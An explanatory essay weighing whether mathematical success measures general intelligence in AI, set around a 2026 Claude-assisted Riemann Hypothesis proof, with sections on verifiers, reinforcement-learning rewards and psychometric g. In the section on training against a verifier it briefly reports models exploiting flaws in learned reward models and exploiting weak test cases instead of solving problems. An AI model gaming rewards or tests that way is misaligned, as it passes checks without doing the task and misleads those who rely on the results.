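# Mathematical achievement as a measure of general intelligence, and whether a superintelligence would quickly solve other problems

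## The argument and the terms it uses

Some AI forecasters argue that success in mathematics is the best single measure of how capable a mind is. They reason that mathematics draws on general ability, that it never runs out of harder problems, and that a sufficiently advanced AI system would solve most other problems so early that only mathematics could still distinguish a strong system from a stronger one. The argument became widely known in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude.

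It consists of three claims:

1. The proxy claim: performance in mathematics is a good proxy measure of general capability.
2. The no-ceiling claim: mathematics offers problems of every difficulty, with no hardest level.
3. The early-solution claim: a superintelligence would solve most problems outside mathematics early in its development, so that only mathematics would still measure it.

Technology executives, including Alexandr Wang of Meta and Elon Musk, defend one or more of these claims, as do some writers on AI risk, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. Those who dispute them include philosophers, specialists in AI evaluation, economic commentators, and AI researchers such as Yann LeCun. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports LeCun's public exchange with Musk.

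### The terms in each claim

General intelligence is the ability to do well across many different kinds of cognitive task. A person who can draft a letter, plan a journey and pick up an unfamiliar card game has a fair amount of it, while a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else has almost none. Researchers have never settled on a definition, but many proposals stress breadth. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) cites Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who condensed some 70 definitions into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the proxy claim, "general capability" means general intelligence in an AI system, and it comes in degrees.

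A proxy measure is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure, as resting pulse does for physical fitness. It works only while the two are correlated. Some heart drugs slow the pulse without making anyone fitter, so a doctor who looked only at the pulse would overestimate the fitness of a patient taking them.

In AI the usual proxy is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, became one. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes Wang's recollection that models began "acing" it in December 2024 with OpenAI's o3. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best systems score so near the maximum that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart or to measure further improvement. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief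 talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* gives the saturation of benchmarks as one of two reasons for Silicon Valley's sudden interest in the Riemann Hypothesis.

The no-ceiling claim implies that mathematics as a whole will never saturate. It relies on open problems, which are precisely stated mathematical questions that nobody has yet answered. One example is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, by some method not yet discovered. Suppose a traveller wants to pass through a large number of cities without visiting any of them twice. Anyone can check a proposed route quickly, but finding one may take a hopelessly long search. Mazur (2005), in a lecture on prime numbers for a lay audience, observes that each important discovery in the field brings new unsolved problems, and this is much of the intuition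 behind the no-ceiling claim. *General intelligence*, an essay on the concept, allows that certain mathematical problems could defeat even very large superintelligences, such as reversing a strong cryptographic hash, a one-way scrambling of data.

Checking the traveller's route is a simple example of using a verifier, a reliable procedure that takes little effort and shows whether a proposed answer is correct. For mathematical proofs, the verifier is a proof assistant, software such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes down a definition of "even" and then each step of the reasoning, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. Lean does not check whether the definitions are the intended ones, so someone who defined "even" wrongly could produce a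 valid proof of a different theorem. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that people therefore still have to confirm that the code states the right problem and rests on no hidden assumptions.

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive domains. The chess program falls far short of this, and a system that argued cases better than the best barristers and designed bridges better than the best engineers would be part of the way there. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which criticises the idea that intelligence runs along a single line, records much the same usage, but without the "far". Hector Zenil of King's College London sets a different threshold in an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026): the system must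 be both superhuman and flawless at abstraction and prediction. Because there is no agreed threshold, two people can agree on everything a system did to produce a proof and still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence.

### How the claims depend on one another

A little notation from Dhar and colleagues makes the relations easier to see. Write $f_M(t)$ for the score of model $M$ on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and let $Q$ be the mix of tasks that one cares about. The generality of the model is its average score over that mix:

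$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

A benchmark replaces the whole mix with a fixed set of tasks $S$ and combines only the scores on those tasks into a figure $E_S(M)$. Let $S$ be a set of mathematical problems. The proxy claim is that $E_S$ ranks models in roughly the same order as $E_G$. The no-ceiling claim is that for any model there are mathematical problems on which it scores near 0, so examiners can always rebuild $S$ to spread the scores out again. The early-solution claim is that if $M$ is a superintelligence, $f_M(t)$ is close to 1 for almost every task $t$ outside mathematics.

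If the early-solution claim is true, two superintelligences will score alike on nearly everything except mathematics, so nearly all the difference between their averages will come from mathematics. At that level the proxy claim holds almost by arithmetic, without any need for a study of correlations. Near human level, scores in law, medicine or programming still vary a good deal between models, and whether a mathematics score predicts them is a question of fact. The proxy claim therefore matters most for systems of roughly human ability.

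If mathematics makes up only a small share of the tasks in $Q$, two superintelligences could differ enormously in mathematics but have nearly the same general capability. Mathematical ability would still distinguish them, but few people outside the subject would have reason to care about the difference.

Each claim can hold without the others. The AIME could have been an excellent guide to general ability and still have saturated, so the proxy claim does not need the no-ceiling claim. Multiplying ever longer numbers has no hardest level, but skill at it is no evidence of skill at anything else. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises a less trivial example, a world in which AI models solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. In that world, the no-ceiling claim would be true and the proxy claim false.

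A superintelligence might likewise solve most problems in medicine and engineering even if mathematics scores had been a poor guide to progress on the way there. Mathematics would remain as a measure only if it had not run out of problems too, so the second half of the early-solution claim depends on the no-ceiling claim. That half also requires mathematics to be the only measure left, but contests between AI systems get harder whenever the opponent improves, so they might still separate strong systems long after ordinary tasks had stopped doing so. If the early-solution claim is false, the argument supports a narrower conclusion, that mathematics may still be a good measure with no upper limit, but one among several.

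Wang has offered a weaker version of the early-solution claim, which does not require that anyone solve the other problems. In Raj's report, Wang says the remaining gaps between AI models and superiority in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and no longer intelligence. If he is right, a disease can stop being a test of intelligence before it is cured, because something other than intelligence is holding up the cure.

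### The Riemann Hypothesis and the Millennium Prize Problems

A prime number is a whole number above 1, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7, that only 1 and itself divide exactly. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and mathematicians have a formula for roughly how many to expect. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the formula gives about 78,628. The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the size of such errors. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann connected them with the zeta function, a rule that turns one complex number into another. A complex number is a point on a plane, and its real part is its horizontal coordinate. The errors depend on where the zeta function equals zero. Some of these zeros are at the negative even numbers and are easy to find. Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part exactly 1/2, which puts them on a single vertical line. The closer the zeros are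 to that line, the more regular the spread of the primes, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Riemann's 1859 Manuscript* (2005).

Progress toward a proof was slow. The zeros in question all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently showed that none lies on the right-hand edge. The mathematician Brian Conrey explains that a zero there would have made the error as large as the estimate. Computers later confirmed that the first 10 trillion zeros are all on the strip's central line. Conrey calls this very compelling evidence, but there are infinitely many zeros, and a single one off that line would make the hypothesis false.

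The hypothesis is also one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced on 24 May 2000, offering one million dollars for each solution. Its scientific board had looked for important classic questions that had gone unsolved for many years. One aim of the prizes, according to the institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*, was to show the public that mathematics still has an open frontier. The problems come from very different parts of mathematics. P versus NP belongs to the theory of computing, while the Navier–Stokes problem concerns whether the equations for the flow of water and air always have solutions. For more than two decades, Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, was the only person to have solved any of the seven.

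### Four meanings of "solving a problem"

Solving a problem can mean finding an answer, showing that it is right, understanding it, or putting it into effect. Which of these is hardest varies greatly from problem to problem.

For the traveller with a list of cities, finding a route is hard but checking that it works is easy. The Riemann Hypothesis is the reverse, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true and all the difficulty lay in proving it. People used to have to understand a proof in order to check it, but proof assistants can now check one without anyone understanding it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that software has certified the Riemann proof but that, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes, no human fully understands it.

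Strictly speaking, mathematics requires an answer and a demonstration. People disagree about whether it also requires understanding. The mathematician William Thurston, in a 1994 essay quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, measured success by whether mathematicians' work enables people to understand and think more clearly about the subject. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) call for publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. None of these standards requires putting a result into effect. The Riemann Hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. Within mathematics, the main consequence of a proof would require no further work, because results that others have proved by assuming the hypothesis would immediately become unconditional.

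Edward Jenner found an answer to smallpox in 1796, when he showed that infection with cowpox protects against it. The vaccine worked even though nobody at the time knew what a virus was, but putting it into effect everywhere took until the late 1970s. For a new drug, showing that the answer is right is also slow, because it requires giving the drug to patients and waiting. No equivalent of Lean exists for the human body. With a famine, there is often little left to find or to show. Starving people need food, or money to buy it, and getting it to them depends on lorries, ports, funding and the consent of whoever controls the roads.

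The early-solution claim therefore means very different things depending on the sense of "solve". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, rejects a view it describes as common, that people who succeed in aligning AI (making it act as they intend) will then use it to solve all their other problems. Solving problems in that sense requires putting the answers into effect. The use of mathematics as a measure of intelligence doesn't require that, because a cure that goes unused for lack of money is still evidence about the mind that found it. But someone must still show that the cure works, which in medicine takes more than reasoning.

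## Why mathematics is thought to test general ability

People who accept the proxy claim have to explain why skill at proving theorems should predict skill at anything else. The simplest explanation is that mathematics is very hard. Alexandr Wang called a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis "the absolute pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment", according to Hindustan Times, and took it as a sign that AI had exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field. This assumes that difficulty is a single scale, so that a system that can do the hardest task can do all the easier ones. But tasks that are hard for people may be easy for machines. Varoquaux (2025), in *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?*, notes that calculators have outdone people at mental arithmetic for decades without anyone calling them superintelligent. People who accept the proxy claim therefore have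 to explain what writing a proof requires, and why other work requires the same thing.

### Long reasoning without mistakes

Sébastien Bubeck, a former Princeton professor who now works at OpenAI, says in the company's podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?* (2026) that solving a serious mathematical problem takes days, weeks or sometimes years of consistent thought. Because a single mistake destroys the argument, a model that writes long proofs must be able to correct itself. Bubeck hopes that models which learn to do this through mathematics will also do it in other fields. He thinks people study mathematics for the same reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* paraphrases him as saying that the point of school mathematics is to force students to think logically, whether or not they ever write proofs.

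A little arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose a proof has 400 steps, a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time, and its errors are independent of one another. The chance that the whole proof is correct is

$$0.995^{400} \approx 0.13$$

or 13%. Now suppose the model rereads its work, and catches and repairs nine errors in ten. The error rate per step falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the chance of a correct proof rises to

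$$0.9995^{400} \approx 0.82$$

or about 82%. On a task of only 20 steps, the same two models would succeed about 90% and 99% of the time, so a short test would hardly separate them. Long proofs magnify small differences in reliability, which is a good reason to use them as a test.

The independence assumption is generous, because a model that has misread a definition may repeat the mistake in fifty places and approve it every time it rereads the proof. But some errors do little damage, since mathematicians can often repair a faulty step without giving up the theorem. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at OpenAI who appeared in the same episode, says much of published mathematics contains minor mistakes and a lot of it contains major ones.

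Much other work also consists of long chains of steps that depend on one another. Ryu used to test chatbots on dividing the costs of a camping trip among three friends who had paid for different things, and on finding a good hour for a video call between Korea, Paris and California. He recalls that models still failed at the first task in early 2025 when it involved 17 purchases. By that summer, they were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the idea that keeping track of many steps is a single ability with many uses.

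Outside mathematics, however, a mistake more often lowers the quality of the result than ruins it. Choosing the wrong flowers, for example, does not ruin a wedding. Planning a wedding also depends on guessing what the guests will enjoy, and care over each step does not make up for guessing badly. Bubeck's argument therefore applies best to work that resembles a proof, such as writing software or designing a bridge.

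In some early results, a person found many of the model's mistakes. Ryu, a professional mathematician, used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about a method in optimization, the branch of mathematics concerned with finding the best of many possible choices. It took him twelve hours over three evenings. He acted as the verifier, doing much of the error correction and steering the model toward approaches that seemed new to him.

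### Clear questions and checkable answers

Bubeck also gives practical reasons for using mathematics to track progress. The questions are unambiguous and the answers can be checked, so everyone agrees on whether a model got them right. Two examiners can reasonably give the same history essay very different marks, but they can't reasonably disagree about whether 7 divides 91.

Bubeck limits this point to mathematics below research level, since research mathematics is harder to evaluate. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations, and after years of review the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer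 check the proof. Proof assistants have since removed most of this difficulty for proofs written in a formal language.

Unambiguous answers that are easy to check make mathematics a good test, but they don't show that it tests general ability. A push-up count is also unambiguous and easy to check, yet it is a poor guide to overall health. The argument that mathematics tests general ability has to rest on the nature of the reasoning it requires.

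### Proofs, programs and ordinary language

Christian Szegedy, then at Google Research, made a more ambitious case in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argued that AI systems could learn general-purpose reasoning by learning to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a language that a proof assistant can check. This translation is called formalization, or autoformalization when a machine does it.

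In a draft from July 2019, Szegedy wrote that anything people can specify precisely counts as mathematics, and that mathematical reasoning is therefore "about reasoning in general". Mathematical reasoning includes working out the consequences of a physical model and confirming that a computer chip does what its designers intended.

Programming is the field closest to mathematics. In a proof assistant, a proof is a kind of program. For example, one shows that a number $n$ is even by giving a number $k$ such that $n = 2k$. A proof that $n + 2$ is even whenever $n$ is even can then be a short program that takes $k$ and returns $k + 1$. Logicians call this link the Curry–Howard correspondence. Szegedy expected that a system with strong formal reasoning could learn to turn a plain description of a task into working code, together with a proof that the code is correct. But programmers often spend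 more effort finding out what the customer wants than writing the code, and the correspondence doesn't help with that.

Szegedy gave several reasons not to train a system on formal mathematics alone, without ordinary language. People have formalized only a tiny fraction of mathematics because the work is so slow. Formalizing Hales's proof alone took more than 20 person-years. A system that developed its own definitions without reference to human writing would produce something like alien mathematics, which people would struggle to decipher. And for each new application, someone would have to formalize the whole subject by hand.

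Learning from human texts would avoid these problems, but it requires a good understanding of language. Mathematicians leave out steps, refer readers to textbooks for basic terms, and sometimes use a word in slightly different senses within the same paper. To formalize such a text, a system has to work out what the author meant.

Szegedy proposed that a system's abilities to translate informal mathematics into formal statements and to reason about them would improve each other. The system reads an informal statement, writes several possible formal versions, and tries to prove or refute each one. It then trains on the versions that turn out to be correct and nontrivial. Better translation gives the system more material to reason about, which improves its reasoning and lets it fill larger gaps in informal arguments. He warned that if the filter is too weak, the system could train on its own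 mistranslations and get steadily worse, and that a translator that does well in one branch of mathematics may never do well in another.

Szegedy's conclusion depends on breadth. His test was whether a system can learn to reason in virtually any area of mathematics it meets. If it could, he thought, it would probably also learn any scientific disciplines "once they are formalized precisely". Long and accurate reasoning alone does not prove general intelligence. Szegedy mentions a 200-terabyte proof from a SAT solver, a program that carried out vastly more steps than any human could but only determines whether a logical formula can be true.

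That condition limits the argument considerably. Chip designers can state exactly what a chip should do, but nobody can state exactly what makes a marriage good or an immigration policy fair, and deciding what to write down is much of the difficulty. Getting the formal statement right is still a problem even in mathematics. Topos Institute (2026) described progress toward autoformalization in 2025 as amazing, but noted that people still checked and corrected the translations. The first of the four challenges it listed was ensuring that the formal version means the same as the original.

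Szegedy's prediction has partly come true, though not in the order he expected. He wanted to build a superhuman mathematician through formalization and reach general reasoning that way, but language models trained on all kinds of text became strong at informal mathematics first. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* (2026) contrasts Google DeepMind's specialised theorem-proving systems, which earned a silver-medal score at the 2024 Olympiad, with its Gemini Deep Think, which worked entirely in natural language and reached a gold-medal score a year later. Formalization on a huge scale came afterwards. The Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than people have ever written, according to Understanding AI. The success of broadly trained models at mathematics is some evidence that mathematical and general ability are connected, but it doesn't show that a model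 which gets better at mathematics will get better at everything else.

### Training against a verifier

The main objection to treating mathematics as a proxy for general ability starts from the merit Bubeck emphasises, which is that mathematical answers are easy to check. Easy checking helps people measure a model, but it also helps them train it and find good answers.

The model above, which completes a 400-step proof 13% of the time, could write twenty separate proofs, and Lean could check them all. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is $1 - 0.87^{20}$, or about 94%. Lean rejects the failures, so the public may see only a correct proof, even though the model usually fails. A doctor who asked the same model for twenty equally complex treatment plans would have no equivalent check, and a plan picked at random would still be right only 13% of the time.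 The finished proof is therefore weaker evidence of self-correction than Bubeck's argument suggests, unless one knows how many attempts the model made and what help it had.

Training widens the gap. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers reward a model whenever a verifier accepts its answer.

1. The developers choose a problem, such as how many of the numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The model writes several attempts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. Suppose its answers are 40, 41, 40 and 31.
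2. The verifier compares each answer with the correct one, which is 40, and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. The rewards here are 1, 0, 1 and 0.
3. The training program compares each attempt with the others in the group and calculates its advantage, a number that is positive for attempts that did better than average and negative for those that did worse.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the better attempts more likely in future and the worse ones less likely.
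5. The developers repeat the process on many other problems, and move to harder ones as the model improves.

For the third step, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the formula used in group relative policy optimization, a popular training method. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $m$ is the mean reward in the group, $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct attempts get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1, a pattern that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also uses as its illustration. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6. If seven in eight succeed, each of the seven gets only about 0.4. A rare success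 therefore gets a much stronger push than a routine one.

If all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The most useful problems are those the model solves only some of the time, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones, which mathematics provides.

No person has to read any of the attempts, so the process can run millions of times. By contrast, a reader who spent five minutes on each of ten million essays would need about 95 years without sleep, and other readers would disagree with many of the marks. Developers do train models on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences and score new answers. The model in training can then exploit flaws in those predictions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human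 Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that this method remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks, and that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

If a good verifier makes training so much easier, progress should be fastest wherever verifiers exist. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* states the general rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose text MarketNews reposted, uses the same idea to explain why models are better at some tasks than others. In his account, they improve quickly at verifiable tasks such as mathematics and programming, while progress on other tasks depends on generalization or on weaker methods such as imitation. Varoquaux made the point about mathematics in early 2025. AlphaZero, a Go program, became superhuman by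 playing tens of millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner, and he expected that proof checking might allow something similar in mathematics. He still thought general superintelligence was far off, because progress in both Go and mathematics relied on success being easy to recognize.

Mathematics scores might once have been a fair guide to a model's general ability, when developers trained models mainly on text of every kind. But after millions of rounds of practice against a mathematical verifier, the scores could rise a long way while other abilities barely moved, just as a drug can slow a patient's pulse without making the patient fitter. A model trained this way may have real mathematical skill and prove theorems as well as anyone, yet be no better at judging which of two job applicants to hire.

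Verifiers also miss errors within mathematics. A checker that looks only at the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* points out that the training method strengthens whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. Programs are usually verified with test cases, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model may learn to exploit weak tests instead of solving the problem. Lean checks every step of a proof, which makes it much harder to fool, so formal proofs are better evidence of reasoning than correct final answers.

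### Whether the skill would spread

Bubeck answers the objection by saying that OpenAI does nothing special for mathematics. He says its training techniques are general and the company applies them to everything. In his view, progress is just easiest to see in mathematics, and he fully expects the same progress in all the sciences. Later events give this some support. According to OpenAI's description of a later episode of its podcast, the model that helped disprove an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in 2026 was a general-purpose one.

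The formula above works for any task, but only if something assigns the rewards, which is possible in only some fields. Besides mathematics, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts programming, formal logic, games and factual questions with answers in a database as verifiable. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) uses the same framework for long tasks in which a model acts in a changing environment, though it still assumes a verifier that marks each completed attempt as a success or a failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, similarly expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything one can definitely test.

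Researchers are also trying to train models without exact answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) looks for ways to construct a useful reward from the question and the model's response when no adequate reference answer exists. It describes exact checks as reliable and hard for a model to manipulate, which suggests that softer rewards are less so. If such methods come to work well for legal advice or business strategy, the objection will be much weaker. Whether mathematics is a good proxy will also matter less, because developers can then better assess those abilities directly.

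Another reply accepts that mathematics is unusually easy to train on but draws the opposite conclusion. Lovre, in *A prediction on AI and mathematics*, argues that pure mathematics allows almost unlimited self-play, in which a system practises on material it generates itself. A system could pose a statement, try to prove or refute it, check the attempt in Lean, and use what it has learned to try something harder. It would not run out of human examples or have to wait for laboratory results. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) likewise notes that automatic feedback from formal systems can make up for scarce data. Lovre expects AI to become superhuman first in pure mathematics, soon afterwards in machine-learning research, and not long after that in "everything".

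But a system that generates its own problems needs a way to choose good ones, because it could prove a billion facts like "382 plus 519 equals 901" and learn very little. Szegedy wrote in 2019 that there was no known way to guide a search automatically toward interesting theorems, which was one of his reasons for preferring to train on human mathematics. Searching for statements that the system finds difficult may not solve the problem, because they may be just as pointless as easy ones.

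If mathematical skill doesn't spread to other abilities, unlimited practice also strengthens the objection, because the more a system can practise mathematics compared with everything else, the further ahead its mathematics will get. Lovre avoids this result only by expecting mathematical ability to "generalize far", which a sceptic denies. Settling the matter requires measuring transfer, by comparing a model's other abilities before and after mathematical training, rather than describing the training method.

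### Solving problems and inventing concepts

So far "mathematics" has mostly meant solving problems that someone else has stated. Mathematicians also invent concepts and decide which questions are worth asking, work they call theory building. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) gives the example of negative numbers, without which nobody could subtract three from two.

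Choosing questions can be a separate talent from answering them. Erdős travelled between universities with a supply of problems and wrote around 1,500 papers. Bubeck describes him as extraordinarily gifted at asking questions, although not all of them were interesting. A more practical example is compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI scanner build a picture from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. A mathematician writing in Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* (2026) says that it required new mathematics and, above all, the right questions. In his judgment, which isn't based on an experiment, current AI could have sped up the work but most likely couldn't have done it alone.

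Some sceptics in online discussions of AI forecasting think that only inventing concepts would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They argue that once people have supplied the right concepts, much of mathematics consists of working through the possibilities, which a machine may be able to do very well without much general ability. They add that "mathematical research" includes both checking a special case and founding a new field, so a machine that can do some of it may be far from doing the rest.

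The way verifiers work supports their view. Lean can reject a false proof but not a useless definition. For example, it would accept a definition of a "blue number" as one that ends in 7 and has an odd number of digits. A concept's value depends on what mathematicians later do with it, which can take decades to become clear. Developers therefore can't train a model to invent good concepts in the way they train it to find correct proofs. If a model became good at inventing them anyway, the skill would probably have come from a more general ability.

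This reasoning has limits too. A good concept often makes proofs shorter, and length is easy to measure, so a partial verifier for concepts may be possible. Most human mathematicians never invent an important concept, and no one concludes that they lack general intelligence. Inventing one would be strong evidence that a model has general intelligence, but failing to do so would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

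People who can solve hard mathematical problems have tended to be good at other things mathematicians value, such as developing new concepts and theories. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) points out that until recently nobody could produce an enormously complicated proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. It argues that AI breaks this correlation. If that is right, success at open problems might be a poor proxy even for mathematical ability in the full sense, let alone for general intelligence.

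The evidence on whether AI can invent concepts is thin and changes quickly. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fields medallist Martin Hairer told a student he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept. By April, Bubeck was saying that OpenAI's models had become so good at asking questions that people were considering writing papers based on them. He gave no examples that an outsider could assess. He also left open whether recombining existing ideas, with some reasoning, can extend knowledge without limit, or whether some discoveries need insight that only humans have.

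The Riemann Hypothesis should have been a good test, because many mathematicians thought it would take new theory. Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prized such problems partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between two separate areas. Eight months later, Hindustan Times asked several mathematicians whether the proof contained either. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but thought at first glance that the full proof used "completely different ingredients". Levent Alpöge credits Claude with surprising suggestions near the end, and himself with directing the work toward combining two earlier ideas. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it too early to say how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing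 techniques. Claude's explanation in ordinary language is more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge has chosen not to release it.

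## Mathematical ability and general intelligence in people

Psychologists have found over more than a century of measurement that people who are good at mathematics are generally good at other things too. Much of the intuition behind the proxy claim probably comes from this pattern, since most people remember a classmate who came top in mathematics and in nearly everything else.

### How psychologists extract the g factor

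The English psychologist Charles Spearman began this line of research in 1904 with *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He tested how finely schoolchildren could distinguish sensations in three of their senses, and asked three people to judge how intelligent the children were. He then calculated the correlation between each sense and each set of judgments. If $x$ and $y$ are a child's distances from the average on two measures, the correlation is

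$$r = \frac{\sum xy}{\sqrt{\sum x^2 \sum y^2}}$$

A correlation is 1 when two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they show no tendency to rise or fall together, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Spearman's nine correlations were all positive and averaged 0.38.

Spearman realised that unreliable measurement makes correlations look too small, because a child who slept badly may do worse than usual on one test and not on the other. To correct for this, he divided the correlation by a measure of how well repeated measurements agreed, about 0.64, and got roughly 0.6. A different method gave 0.54, which he adopted to be safe. He had repeated only one of his measurements and had to assume that the others were equally unreliable.

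The g factor is the single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a large group and finds these correlations (the numbers are invented):

| | Vocabulary | Shapes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Vocabulary | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shapes | | | 0.30 |

If one factor produces all these correlations, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. The loading of mathematics, $\lambda_M$, then follows from its correlations with vocabulary ($V$) and shapes ($S$):

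$$\lambda_M^2 = \frac{r_{MV}\, r_{MS}}{r_{VS}} = \frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42} = 0.64$$

So mathematics has a loading of 0.8. Dividing its correlations with the other tests by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.7 for vocabulary, 0.6 for shapes and 0.5 for memory. The psychologist can now check the assumption of a single factor. If it is right, the correlation should be 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 between vocabulary and memory, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 between shapes and memory. Both match the table. Real scores never match exactly, so software finds the loadings that fit best.

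Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences between people that the factor accounts for. Here that share is 64% for mathematics and 25% for memory. On real mental tests it is typically 40 to 50%.

A g factor doesn't prove that the brain has a single general-purpose mechanism. Spearman pointed out that a correlation can come from a shared cause, as when two men's fortunes rise and fall together because they own the same shares, or from a complicated interaction of forces. According to a later theory called mutualism, a child's abilities are only weakly related at first and become more closely related as each helps the others to grow.

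### Mathematics compared with other school subjects

In *Intelligence and educational achievement*, Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children who took a reasoning test at 11 and national examinations (GCSEs) in up to 25 subjects at 16. The correlation between the g factor at 11 and an overall factor in the examination results was 0.81. General intelligence accounted for 58.6% of the differences in mathematics results (a correlation of about 0.77), 48% in English (about 0.69), and 18.1% in art and design (about 0.43).

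Suppose someone has to guess a pupil's intelligence score on the usual scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points. If they know nothing about the pupil, they will typically be off by about 15 points. Knowing the mathematics result reduces the error to about 10 points, and knowing the English result instead reduces it to about 11, so mathematics is only a slightly better guide. Examination results also depend on things other than g, since girls did better than boys in every subject except physics without having any advantage in g.

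The comparison may also favour mathematics unfairly. Peng, Wang and colleagues note in *A Meta-Analysis on the Relation Between Fluid Intelligence and Reading/Mathematics* that reasoning tests with verbal and numerical questions partly test school skills, which inflates their correlation with school results. They cite the study of English children as an example. GL Education's *CAT4 International Technical Report* makes it possible to see how much this matters, because it gives correlations between a later version of the same test and GCSE grades for about 91,000 pupils in 2019. GL Education publishes the test, so it has an interest in high figures, but no obvious reason to favour one subject over another.

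| GCSE subject | Whole test | Verbal part only | Non-verbal part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Geography | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| English language | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Art and design | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

On the verbal part alone, mathematics is barely ahead of geography. On the non-verbal part, which also doesn't rely on numbers, it again leads by 0.10. The number questions therefore explain only part of the advantage of mathematics.

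Peng and colleagues avoided the problem by using only non-verbal tests of fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. Across 680 studies and 374,577 participants, they found that fluid intelligence had an average correlation of 0.41 with mathematics and 0.38 with reading. Within mathematics, the correlation was 0.43 for word problems and 0.35 for calculation, which somewhat supports the idea that longer reasoning draws more on general ability. But nearly all of this was school mathematics, and only 13 of the 1,129 correlations came from tests of fractions and algebra.

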